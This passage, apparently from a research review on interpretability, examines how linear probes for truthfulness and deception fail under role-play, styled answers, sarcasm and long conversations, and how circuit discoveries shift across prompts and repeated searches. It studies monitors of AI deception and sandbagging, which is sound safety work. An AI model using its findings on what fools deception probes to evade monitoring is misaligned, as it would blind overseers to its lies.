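The probe might have learned to detect the answer the conversation calls for, which is normally the factual one. To rule this out, the team retrained it on questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, so that the new direction had to score factual answers higher in both cases. The team used this direction for the main experiments.

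These experiments replayed two existing conversations to the model as though it had taken part in them. One was a published conversation in which a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, the model explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The more robust direction still worked on general science questions but reversed on questions about the conversation's topic.

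The team summarised the readings in a margin score:

margin = sum over questions of (score of the factual answer − score of the non-factual answer)

The margin is positive when factual answers score higher and negative when the order has reversed. Here is an example with invented scores. It counts "No" as the factual answer to whether the model experiences qualia (subjective experiences), as the study does:

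| Question | Answer | Score at the start | Score after the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can sound travel through a vacuum? | No (factual) | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| | Yes | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Do you experience qualia? | No (factual) | 1.5 | −1.0 |
| | Yes | −0.5 | 2.0 |

At the start, the margins are 5.0 for sound and 2.0 for qualia, for a total of 7.0. After the conversation, they are 4.5 and −3.0, for a total of 1.5. The total is still positive even though the qualia margin has become negative. This is why Lampinen and colleagues calculated separate margins for general questions and for those related to the conversation.

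The margin also stays the same when the scores of both answers shift equally. If every score in the table fell by 4, the margins would not change, but every answer would score below zero, and an alarm with a threshold of zero would flag them all as false. In the consciousness conversation, the scores of all answers moved somewhat towards "non-factual", in addition to the reversal.

The model's answers changed along with the readings. Its accuracy fell from 77.8% to 0% on questions about chakras, but only from 99% to 95% on general facts. A monitor that used these readings to flag false statements would therefore have failed on the topic where the model had started making them.

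Several more results suggest that the reading depends on the role the model is playing. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the readings switched each time the speaker changed. After the chakra conversation, one exchange in which the model criticised its earlier answers undid part of the reversal. Science-fiction stories with similarly strange content had much less effect. The team thinks role-play explains these results better than a lasting change in what the model knows.

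The team chose the layer partly by performance on general questions in these same conversations, which favoured the probe. They also used only a small number of conversations. The right answers about consciousness are open to dispute, so the chakra result is stronger than the consciousness result. The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter model and largely absent in the smallest model, which has 4 billion parameters. Qwen3 14B, from another developer, showed the opposite-day reversal, but it answered the consciousness questions no better than chance, so the team could not test the rest.

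The main experiments do not show that the model uses this direction, because the team recorded activations after the answer. In a separate experiment, the team steered along a direction read just before the answer. With no earlier conversation, this pushed the model towards "Yes", and the effect hardly changed in the consciousness conversation. After the chakra conversation, however, it pushed the model towards "No". A direction's steering effect at the start of a conversation may therefore not hold later on.

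### Deception probes in new styles

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that linear probes could detect deception with AUROCs above 0.96. Kumar found AUROCs of at least 0.998 on the questions dataset in all four Gemma 3 models, then tested the same probes on answers in eight styles, including pirate talk, poetry and sarcasm. The average AUROC fell to 0.652 in the 1B model, 0.759 in the 4B model, 0.609 in the 12B model and 0.485 in the 27B model. Kumar suggests that larger models follow style instructions more closely and so overwrite more of the cues the probes had learned.

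Adding answers in four of the styles to the training data seemed to solve the problem. The averages for the four styles left out of training were:

| Experiment and training data | 4B | 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Original experiment, plain answers only | 0.778 | 0.485 |
| Later experiment, plain answers only | 0.916 | 0.921 |
| Later experiment, plain answers and four other styles | 0.979 | 0.983 |

Kumar concludes that the collapse came entirely from narrow training data. But in the 27B model, most of the recovery appears before the probe is trained on any styled answers. Kumar attributes this to the later experiment's use of layer 34 instead of layer 27. The styled answers may have helped to identify the better layer, but training the probe on them raised the average only from 0.921 to 0.983. Kumar does not explain the similar jump in the 4B model. A researcher who wants a more robust probe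 should therefore use varied data both to compare layers and to train the probe.

Even the improved probe may not detect deception. In 29–41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model had ignored the instruction to deceive and answered correctly. The original probe scored between 0.998 and 1.000 whether or not the model had given a false answer, which suggests that it detects the instruction. It could still be useful for finding models that operate under such instructions, but it would have to be labeled as a detector of instructions to deceive.

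The instructions also strongly influence which direction a probe learns. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* compares 2,000 probes trained with different facts, layers, choices of tokens, and pairs of honest and dishonest instructions. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variance in performance, the layer 2.7%, the facts 2.5% and the tokens 0.6%. In a second model, Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions accounted for 71.0%. For probes of this type, a test on new facts is therefore much less informative than a test with new instructions.

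The same study reports an average gain of 0.108 from matching probes to the type of deception. This figure is optimistic because the researchers picked the best of 16 probes for each dataset after seeing the results. When they picked the best probe using half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance. On artificial datasets written for each type of deception, the matched probe ranked in the top three in 8 of 16 cases, compared with 3 expected by chance.

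The benefit also varied widely. On answers given under pressure to lie, the AUROC rose from 0.374 to 0.697, a large gain, but 0.697 is still too low for a dependable alarm. On simple lies, it went from 0.984 to 0.985. An organisation that knows which type of deception it is worried about should build its probe around that type and test it on examples of that type from another source.

Nearly all these datasets instruct the model to deceive or give it a role to play. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) tests transfer between instructed and spontaneous deception. A developer who wants to monitor spontaneous deception needs this test most, and success on instructed lies is not a substitute for it.

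### False alarms and confounds

A probe can rank deceptive answers above honest ones and still flag harmless text. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested two of Goldowsky-Dill's probes on answers that were false or contained a lie but deceived nobody. Both probes flagged 87–100% of sarcastic remarks, answers in a "wrong answers only" game and lines recited by an actor. They flagged less than 36% of paraphrases, translations and statements by a visiting alien.

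The probes responded very differently to recitals and translations, although both contained lies from the same deception dataset. Accurate detection of falsehood wouldn't explain that difference, though it could explain why the probes flagged sarcastic remarks, which are false. The rate for the alien may be low simply because its statements were true. In the paper's printed example, it correctly names Russia as the largest country.

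The two probes disagreed most about answers from a medieval peasant character with outdated beliefs. The probe trained on role-play flagged 96% of these answers as deceptive, and the one trained on honest and dishonest instructions flagged 4%. A false-positive rate near 96% would make a probe useless as an alarm, and even a much lower rate could be too high if real deception is rare. Gupta and colleagues recommend that every test include negative controls, which are cases like this that resemble deception but aren't.

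In a further set of tests to help identify what the probes respond to, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, collected 8,916 answers from three models. The models answered questions as a helpful assistant and as characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. An answer counted as a lie if it contradicted what the same model said as the assistant. A probe could pass the basic version by detecting the character's prompt, so they also placed both the assistant's answer and the character's answer after that prompt.

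In another test, correct answers break an instruction and wrong ones obey it. The model has to calculate 7 + 6 and put the answer in square brackets, and the choices are "(13)" and "[11]". A probe that tracks obedience would call the wrong answer honest. Some of the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B were:

| What the probe was trained on | Answers after their own prompts | Both after the character's prompt | Correct answer breaks the instruction |
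|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Role-play with a reason to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict given information | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Facts, negated facts and forced wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The last row shows the team's own probe. Its training data included questions with an instruction to answer wrongly, followed by both the right and the wrong answer, each labelled true or false. In these examples the wrong answer was the one that obeyed the instruction, so the probe could not substitute obedience for truth.

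The perfect score on the instruction test is unsurprising because the training data targeted that confound. The 0.976 is better evidence because none of the 15 characters appeared in the new probe's training data. The new probe also scored at least 0.900 on both versions of the character test in all three models. In Gemma 4 31B, however, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on all of the team's confound tests but scored only 0.171 with both answers after the character's prompt. Some confounds evidently remain unidentified, and the new probe could depend on one of them.

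### Narrow training data or a changing representation

A direction can fail in a new context for two main reasons. The training data may have been too narrow, so the probe learned a mixture of the concept and things that happened to accompany it. In that case, a better direction exists, and training a probe on more varied data could find it. Alternatively, the model may represent the concept differently in the new context, so that no fixed direction captures it in both the old and new contexts.

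Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first shows whether an answer is the one the conversation calls for, and the second shows more weakly whether it is true:

| Context | True answer | False answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | (3, 1) | (−3, −1) |
| Opposite day | (−3, 1) | (3, −1) |

1. In ordinary conversation, the difference of means is (6, 2), which depends mostly on the first coordinate.
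2. On opposite day, this direction gives the true answer a score of 6·(−3) + 2·1 = −16 and the false answer a score of +16, so it reverses.
3. If the researcher pools both contexts, the average true answer is (0, 1) and the average false one is (0, −1). Their difference, (0, 2), works in both contexts.
4. If the second coordinate did not exist, the pooled difference would be zero and no fixed direction would work.

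Comparing the directions from the two contexts can't settle the question. On opposite day the difference of means is (−6, 2), which has a cosine similarity of −0.8 with (6, 2). The two point in almost opposite directions, even though one direction works in both contexts. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found that adding context consistently changes the angle and size of truth vectors. The second explanation predicts such changes, but they don't rule out a shared direction.

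A two-step test can distinguish these explanations. The researcher first trains a new probe on labelled examples from the new context. If it fails on other examples from that context, a linear probe can't read the concept there. If it succeeds, the researcher trains a pooled probe on many contexts together and tests it on new examples from those contexts and on contexts left out of training. If the pooled probe works on the left-out contexts, the original data were too narrow. If it fails only on those contexts, the training data may still lack variety. If it fails even on contexts it was trained on, although a separate probe works in each, the representation probably changes between contexts. Centring the activations within each context first, as *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* does, prevents a simple shift in the averages from looking like a change of direction.

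Kumar attributes the poor transfer between the three datasets to deception types that occupy different regions of the activation space. The matrix alone can't establish this. It shows that each probe works on the dataset it was trained on and fails on the others, which fits both explanations, and it includes no probe trained on all three datasets together. Kumar also argues that no single direction represents deception, because the main axis of variation alone reached an AUROC of only 0.61–0.80. But the main axis may not be the best direction. Each linear probe also uses a single direction, and it separated the examples within its own dataset almost perfectly.

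There is better evidence that a transferable direction often exists but training the probe fails to find it. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe for Llama-3.1-8B on role-play data. It scored 0.706 and 0.874 on two insider trading datasets and 0.606 on a dataset about sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Probes trained on these new datasets scored between 0.869 and 0.950, even though they could use only the 100 main axes of variation in the role-play activations. Those axes therefore already contained the information needed to score higher on the new datasets.

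They then built a subset of the 100 axes by repeatedly adding the one that most improved results on the new dataset. They still trained the probe's weights only on role-play. With subsets of 8 to 15 axes, the probe nearly matched those trained on the new data. The original probe gave the most weight to other axes, and a probe restricted to those axes transferred no better than the original.

This search needs labels from the new domain, so its result is an upper limit. To choose axes without those labels, Yoo and Skapars had a language model read the most extreme role-play examples on each axis and judge whether the contrast between them would carry over to other settings. Training on the 19 highest-rated axes raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on the first insider-trading dataset, 78% of the way to the limit. On sandbagging, it rose only from 0.606 to 0.662, 25% of the way. The study covers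 one model and one training dataset, but the method is easy to try.

Narrow training data better explains the failures on characters set up in a prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a probe on varied facts, and it worked on characters that were not in its training data. Their models included Gemma 3 27B, in which the factuality direction had reversed. Narrow training data also explains the opposite-day result, because adding the opposite-day prompt to the training data produced a direction that still worked under that prompt.

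The reversal in longer conversations remains unexplained. Von Klinski's team used only single exchanges, and an easy first step would be to run the sturdier lie probe on the chakra conversation. If it also reversed, the next step would be to train a probe on conversation-related questions from a range of long conversations and test it on new ones, which Lampinen and colleagues did not do.

The answer determines how a developer should fix a failed alarm. If the data were too narrow, the developer can add the missing contexts and retrain the same kind of probe. If the representation changes with context, more data for a single direction won't help, and the developer needs separate probes for different contexts or a method that takes context into account. A factuality or deception probe validated on single questions should not count as evidence about the fiftieth exchange of a conversation until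 someone has tested it on long conversations.

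## Testing a circuit on new prompts and repeated searches

A circuit, like a direction, can fail on new inputs. Researchers usually find a circuit using a few hundred prompts built from a handful of templates, then report its average faithfulness on more prompts of the same kind. They also tend to run the search only once, although a second run might return a different circuit. Before relying on a circuit, researchers should compare it with random circuits, test it on new kinds of prompts and repeat the search that produced it.

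Most of the studies below define a circuit by its edges, the connections through which one head or MLP reads what an earlier one wrote to the residual stream. GPT-2 Small has 156 heads and MLPs but tens of thousands of edges. Ablating an edge replaces only what passes along that connection, so the earlier component still sends its normal output along its other edges.

### Ideal circuits and random circuits

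Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the properties of an ideal circuit into statistical tests and applied them to six circuits. Two came from networks that a compiler had built from a known program, so the team knew the correct circuits. Researchers had found the other four in trained networks. In GPT-2 Small, one circuit performs indirect object identification (IOI), and another completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. In very small transformers, an induction circuit continues repeated sequences, and a docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function.

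The three tests for an ideal circuit work as follows:

- **Equivalence:** On each prompt, the test records whether the circuit or the full network scores higher. If they are equally good, each should win about half the time. The team allowed anything between 40% and 60%.
- **Independence:** The test removes the circuit and scores what is left. If the circuit did all the work, these scores should be unrelated to those of the intact network across prompts.
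- **Minimality:** The test looks for edges the circuit doesn't need. To learn how much change to expect from removing a useless edge, the team added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new edges and measured the effect, at least 1,000 times per circuit. An edge of the real circuit should matter more than 90% of these random ones.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
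|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A pass means only that the test found no violation. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the first two tests miss a violation, and with few prompts a poor circuit could pass. The failures are more informative, showing that about half the edges of the greater-than circuit and a fifth of those in the IOI circuit could be removed without any loss of faithfulness.

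None of these tests involves random circuits, but two easier ones do. For the sufficiency test, the team built 100 random circuits by following random paths from the network's input to its output until they had enough edges. The real circuit passes if the data show that it is more faithful than at least 90% of such circuits. With 100 random circuits and the usual 5% significance level, it has to beat 96 of them. (If the true share were exactly 90%, it would beat 95 or more about 5.8% of the time by luck, and 96 or more about 2.4%.)

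All four discovered circuits passed easily. The IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the network's edges, and the other two beat random circuits containing 30%. But even large random circuits are a weak baseline, because they probably omit some edges the task needs. If a task needs 100 particular edges and a random circuit keeps each edge with a probability of 90%, the chance that it keeps all 100 is 0.9^100, or about 0.003%. A circuit that can't beat random circuits of equal size isn't worth testing further, but beating them shows only that the search did better than chance. It doesn't show that the circuit is complete or correctly described.

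The second of the easier tests checks whether removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. All four circuits passed when the random edges came from outside the circuit being tested. When the random edges could come from anywhere in the network, the docstring circuit failed.

Shi and colleagues found that, for IOI and greater-than, removing the whole network did less damage than removing the circuit alone. They replaced removed activations with their values on a similar prompt with different key words. Replacing every activation makes the network answer the other prompt, but replacing only some mixes the two prompts, which can move the output further from the right answer. This mixing probably explains the result, which did not occur when they set removed activations to zero instead. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough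 to judge it.

### The IOI circuit on prompts it should fail

Wang and colleagues (2022) described the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small as finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice and outputting the one that remains. A researcher can use this description to work out which prompts should defeat the circuit. Wang and colleagues tried some of these prompts on the model and saw its performance drop, but they did not run the circuit itself on them.

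Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the indirect object identification circuit on altered prompts. In the usual prompt, John and Mary go to the store, and then John gives someone a drink. The team inserted "Mary was happy" between these two events. Both names then occur twice, so discarding repeated names leaves no answer. In another variant, "Mary" occurs three times, so a circuit that discarded the most frequent name would answer "John".

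The results below are logit differences between the right name and the wrong one, averaged over 200 prompts of each kind. Faithfulness here is the circuit's average difference divided by the network's.

| Prompt | Full network | Circuit alone | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The network performs worse on the new prompts, but the circuit performs almost as well as before. In the last variant, the network gives the right name odds of about 3 to 1, while the circuit gives it about 24 to 1. A researcher who measured only the circuit's accuracy would conclude that it generalises almost perfectly.

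Nainani and colleagues traced the difference to the way researchers test a circuit in isolation:

1. On the original prompts, only the second "John" sends an important signal into the heads that detect repetition. The circuit therefore includes the paths from that word and leaves out those from the others.
2. On the new prompts, the second "Mary" is a repetition too. In the full network, one of the S-inhibition heads, which normally suppress the repeated name, divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John".
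3. In the isolated circuit, an average replaces everything that arrives by paths outside it, including the paths from the second "Mary". Only "John" then registers as repeated.
4. The S-inhibition heads suppress "John", and the name movers copy "Mary".

The test procedure removes the conflicting evidence, which gives the circuit the answer. This makes no difference on the original prompts because they repeat only one name, so nobody could have noticed it there.

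The team then searched for new circuits on the new prompts. These circuits contained every head of the original and shared 92% and 85% of its edges. The additional edges came from the added words. The team takes this as a sign that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. That is fair for the list of heads, but the three-step description does not generalise, because it can't explain how GPT-2 still prefers "Mary" when both names are repeated.

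### Worst cases

An average can also hide failures among the prompts the researchers did use. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the prompts on which a circuit's output differs most from the network's. They measured the difference by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the network (M) and the circuit (C) give to every possible next token t:

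KL = sum over t of M(t) · log(M(t) / C(t))

The divergence is 0 when the circuit and the full network give every token the same probability. If the network were certain of one token, a divergence of 5 would mean that the circuit gave that token a probability of e^−5, or about 0.7%.

For each of three circuits they combined 1,000 prompts with 1,000 others that supplied the replacement activations:

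| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |

The prompts on which the IOI circuit performed worst often involved a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that components outside the circuit are inactive in ordinary contexts and become active in romantic ones, but they did not look for these components. The prompts used only eight objects, so there may be other failures of this kind. For the docstring circuit, seven of the ten worst cases had the same replacement prompt, which made the circuit predict a variable called "file" that did not occur in the real prompt.

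The greater-than circuit did much better, and its worst cases are easy to understand. They combine a late year such as 94, for which few answers are correct, with a replacement year such as 01, for which nearly all are. Even in its ten worst cases, the circuit's top answer matched the network's.

The IOI circuit scores poorly even on average, although Wang and colleagues reported that it reaches 87% of the model's performance. Two differences in method probably explain much of the gap. Wang and colleagues measured logit difference, which compares only two names, while the test here used KL divergence, which covers the whole vocabulary. They also took their replacement values from sentences of the same form, whereas the replacement prompts here could also differ in the object and the place. This makes the test here harsher, because it removes information about the object, which the circuit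 was never supposed to carry. The maximum values are most useful for choosing which prompts to examine more closely.

The number of prompts needed for a worst-case estimate depends on the percentile being bounded, the confidence required and the tightness of the bound. The largest of n independent values is at least as high as the true p-quantile with probability 1 − p^n. For the 95th percentile (p = 0.95), 59 prompts therefore give 95% confidence (1 − 0.95^59 = 0.951). The 99th percentile takes 299. The largest value is a loose bound, since it may lie far above the true percentile. Tighter bounds take more prompts. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that using the sample's 96th percentile to bound the true 95th with 95% confidence takes 1,282 prompts. Using the sample's 99.95th percentile to bound the true 99.9th with 99.9% confidence takes 31,236.

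The bound holds only if the draws are independent. The team's million combinations came from 1,000 prompts and 1,000 replacements, so it counts them as only 1,000 draws. The bound also covers only prompts from the same source. Because the list has eight objects, more draws won't show what happens with a ninth.

### Transfer between variants of a task

New prompts can be harder for a network even when it uses the same mechanism. To check whether the mechanism has changed, a researcher can find a second circuit on the new prompts and test each circuit on the other's prompts. Rai and colleagues did this for four tasks in GPT-2 Small and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They wrote 32 prompt variants, changing the grammar, complexity or subject matter but not the task. In indirect object identification, for example, they used three people instead of two, or letters instead of names.

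For each pair of variants i and j from the same task, they calculated

shortfall (i → j) = faithfulness of circuit j on prompts j − faithfulness of circuit i on prompts j

Transfer failed if the shortfall was larger than random variation in the test prompts could explain. The results for 136 pairs were:

| Task | Both directions work | One works | Neither works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 3 | 14 | 4 |
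| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In entity binding, the model reads a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and has to say what one of the boxes contains. This task supplies 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect entity binding. The largest published drop in faithfulness also comes from this task. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit found on questions about the first item had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Transfer weakened steadily as the tested item got further from the item used to find the circuit.

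A one-way transfer is hard to interpret because the mechanism for one variant may include everything the other needs, or the two may overlap only in part. Rai and colleagues therefore treat the seven pairs that failed in both directions as the strongest evidence that a model handles two variants of a task differently. These pairs occurred for IOI in all three models and for entity binding in the two larger ones.

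The criterion fails a circuit only when its faithfulness is too low. A circuit with a faithfulness of 2.59, like the one in the triple-"Mary" test, would pass even though it behaves quite unlike the network. Some of the successful transfers might be of this kind, which is a reason to report the raw values as well as the pass/fail results.

A circuit can also work on two sets of prompts because it contains a separate mechanism for each. The same team showed this by mixing tasks on purpose. In the 8-billion-parameter model, Llama-3.1-8B, the circuits for addition and entity binding do not work on each other's task, but a circuit found on an even mixture of prompts works on both:

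| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit shares 28% of its edges with both single-task circuits, 15% with only the addition circuit and 55% with only the entity-binding circuit, while 2% appear in neither. It is essentially the two single-task circuits combined. Each circuit contained 5% of the network's edges, or roughly 50,000 for a model of this size, which left plenty of room for both. High faithfulness on a varied set of prompts is therefore not evidence that a single mechanism handles them all.

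The mixing happens because search methods average each edge's importance over all prompts, then keep the edges whose average is above a cut-off. Suppose one edge has an importance of 1 on addition prompts and 0 on the others, and a second edge has the reverse. In an even mixture, both average 0.5, so a cut-off of 0.3 keeps both. A third edge with an importance of 1 on only 5% of prompts and 0 on the rest averages 0.05 and is dropped. A search could miss whatever GPT-2 does with kisses and necklaces for this reason.

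Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by which edges matter on them before searching for circuits. On a mixture of IOI and sequence-completion prompts, every group contained only one of the two tasks. The method also largely separated the variants in all seven pairs that had failed in both directions. In four of those pairs, the resulting circuits each clearly covered a different variant, compared with two of seven for a random split. For the other 129 pairs, the grouping was not consistently better than a random split. It can therefore help generate hypotheses about where mechanisms differ, but a transfer test is still needed to confirm them.

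### Repeating the search

A second search may return different edges even on the same kind of prompt. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, argue that a circuit is an estimate from a sample and should come with a margin of error. They resampled the prompts from the dataset 100 times and reran the whole search each time, a procedure called bootstrapping. They also varied the wording of the prompts and the settings of the method.

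They describe instability at three stages. The effect of removing an edge varies widely from prompt to prompt, even when the researchers calculate it exactly. The fast approximations that most searches use add more noise. Selecting edges by score then turns small differences in scores into different circuits. Suppose a search keeps the top 100 edges, and the 100th has an average score of 0.050 while the 101st has 0.049. If each average has an independent standard error of 0.005, the two edges would swap places on a new sample of prompts about 44% of the time. Many other edges near the cut-off are similarly likely to swap.

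This matters only if the different circuits do different things. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a simple copying task. The model reads a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C, and should continue with D. The team ran the search on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The words came from one of four frequency bands in the models' training data, or from a mixture of all four. Three searches for each combination of model and word set gave 75 circuits.

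The team compared circuits by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that occur in either. Two 100-edge circuits that share 50 edges have a similarity of 50/150, or 0.33. The last column below shows a circuit's accuracy on the test prompts of another search in the same band, relative to its accuracy on the test prompts of its own search.

| Model | Similarity within a band | Similarity between bands | Relative accuracy on another search's prompts |
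|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.990 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.998 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.999 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.478 | 0.465 | 1.004 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.366 | 1.017 |

The second column shows that most of the large difference in edges between rare and common words also appears between repeated searches in the same band. Running only one search per band would therefore have overstated how much the edges depend on word frequency. In the largest model, only 21–27% of edges recurred in all three searches, yet the circuits performed equally well.

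Some edges appeared in only one condition. To test whether they helped specifically on that band, the team added them to the core of edges found in all five conditions. In Pythia-1.4b, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on the band where the search had found them and by an average of 0.733 on the others. The gain on other bands was 97% as large as the gain on the original band, and in the other models it was 81% to 96% as large. In all but the smallest model, edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the core and the full circuit.

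Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the circuits are interchangeable. The likely reason is redundancy. If two routes through the network do the same job, the search can remove either one, depending on tiny differences in the prompts. In a direct test that supports this reading, the team replaced the residual stream at the final token of one prompt with its value from a prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted activation at least 94% of the time, about as often as when the activation came from a prompt in the same band.

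The circuits in Pythia-1.4b are not quite interchangeable. Its circuits for rarer words were 92.1% accurate on more common words, but its circuits for common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. The team attributes this difference to circuit size, since the rare-word circuits have somewhat more edges. In a second task, matching verbs to their subjects, circuits again differed in structure and transferred well. But the rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, and in four of the five models the common-word circuits transferred better.

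A finding of no difference is informative only if the test could have detected one. The researchers therefore trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table, depending on the first token. In six networks, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and that answering from the table depended on MLPs. This time, the same search and comparison found a large difference. Circuits for the same rule had a similarity of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly, while circuits for different rules had a similarity of 0.21, and edges specific to one rule brought no benefit on the other. The method can clearly detect two separate mechanisms, but it is less certain how well it would detect two that share most of their heads.

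### Choices that change the score

Two researchers can test the same circuit on the same prompts and get very different scores if they treat the edges the search did not select differently. Edge-level evaluation keeps the normal signal only on the selected edges, while source-level evaluation keeps it on all outgoing edges of every component with at least one selected edge. If a head has 200 outgoing edges and the search selected one, source-level evaluation keeps the other 199 as well.

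Bayat Makou and colleagues compared edge-level and source-level evaluation on the core, the set of edges common to all five conditions. In Pythia-1.4b, the core's accuracy was about 12% at edge level and about 97% at source level, a difference of 85 percentage points. In the smallest model, the difference was 22 points. Complete circuits work well even at edge level, but the figures for the core show that a circuit can score well at source level because of edges outside it. Source-level evaluation is reasonable if the claim is only that certain heads matter, but a claim about how those heads connect has to be tested at edge level.

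The replacement value also affects the result. When the replacement came from another prompt, edges found in only one band had a small but significant accuracy advantage on that band (0.016 to 0.029). With zero ablation, the advantage practically disappeared. The team attributes the advantage to the ablation method. This is plausible, but zero ablation had also reduced accuracy in the three larger models nearly to chance, which left little to measure.

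The third choice is the measure of performance. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, applied the same rule for accepting a circuit with four different measures. The rule accepted a circuit in 99.7% of cases when the measure was the damage from removing the circuit, but in only 22% when it was how well the circuit worked alone. Mahale summarizes a 2024 warning from Miller, Chughtai and Saunders that faithfulness scores depend on the researcher's choices as well as on the circuit.

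### What two analysts would conclude

Mahale asked whether such choices change a reader's conclusion. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the general logic of those systems. If a company used a circuit for this purpose, a second analyst with the same model and tools should reach a compatible description.

The study used one model, GPT-2 Small, and one task, IOI. It tried every combination of published options for the search objective, ablation, replacement prompts, measure, threshold, prompt template and random sample. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers do most of the computation and how widely it is spread.

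Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement (41%) was that many components in the early layers produce the behaviour. The next most common (28%) was that a few components in the late layers produce it. The median pair of circuits had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.04.

Part of this disagreement comes from circuit size. The same method with a different threshold returns a larger circuit, which reaches different layers. When Mahale left size out of the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, the disagreement fell to 27%, which is still high for a question as basic as which third of the network performs the computation. Random circuits of equal size disagreed 38% of the time, so the search produces more agreement than chance, but not enough for two analysts to agree reliably.

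Standardizing any one choice would not solve the problem. Fixing the performance measure reduced the original 73% to 59%. Fixing any other choice changed the figure by at most about three points, and fixing the random sample of prompts made practically no difference.

Mahale also rejects the idea that these circuits are different versions of one mechanism. Two circuits agreed on 60.3% of prompts, in the sense that both chose the right name or both chose the wrong one. Cohen's kappa corrects this for the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce, which works out at about 59.7%:

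kappa = (0.603 − 0.597) / (1 − 0.597) ≈ 0.015

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, which suggests that the circuits succeed on unrelated prompts. This evidence is weaker for the smallest circuits, which had only ten edges and made up a third of the total. They chose the right name about 51% of the time, roughly the chance rate, so their kappa would be near zero whatever mechanism they came from. Kappa also stayed below 0.05 for larger circuits, where this objection is weaker. Settling the question would require comparing only circuits that do the task well, then testing whether edges found with one setting help circuits found with another.

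### Different edges and different mechanisms

Most of the apparent conflict between these studies comes from differences in what each one changed. Rai and colleagues and Mahale find that circuits for one task differ in what they do, while Bayat Makou and colleagues find that they differ only in appearance. In their study of copying, Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the form of the prompt and changed how common the words were. Rai and colleagues changed the form itself, such as the number of people or the position of the item in question. The two teams agree where their tasks are closest, since all nine pairs in sequence completion, which is also a copying task, transferred in both directions. Mahale changed the method of analysis. The one step that resembles the repeated searches, drawing a new sample of prompts, had almost no effect on the statements.

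Repeated searches on the same kind of prompt also return different edges, so different edges are weak evidence of different mechanisms. Stronger evidence is that a circuit found on one kind of prompt fails on another, particularly if the failure occurs in both directions. Even then, a circuit may fail on new prompts only because it lacks a few input edges. The IOI circuit stopped matching the network when a second "Mary" appeared in the prompt, although the circuits found on the new prompts used all the same heads.

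| Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Edges differ, and each circuit works on the other's prompts | No evidence of different mechanisms; the search probably chose between redundant routes |
| Only one circuit works on the other's prompts | One may contain the other, or the harder prompts may need a few more edges |
| Neither works on the other's prompts, but repeated searches on one kind of prompt do transfer | Good evidence of different mechanisms |
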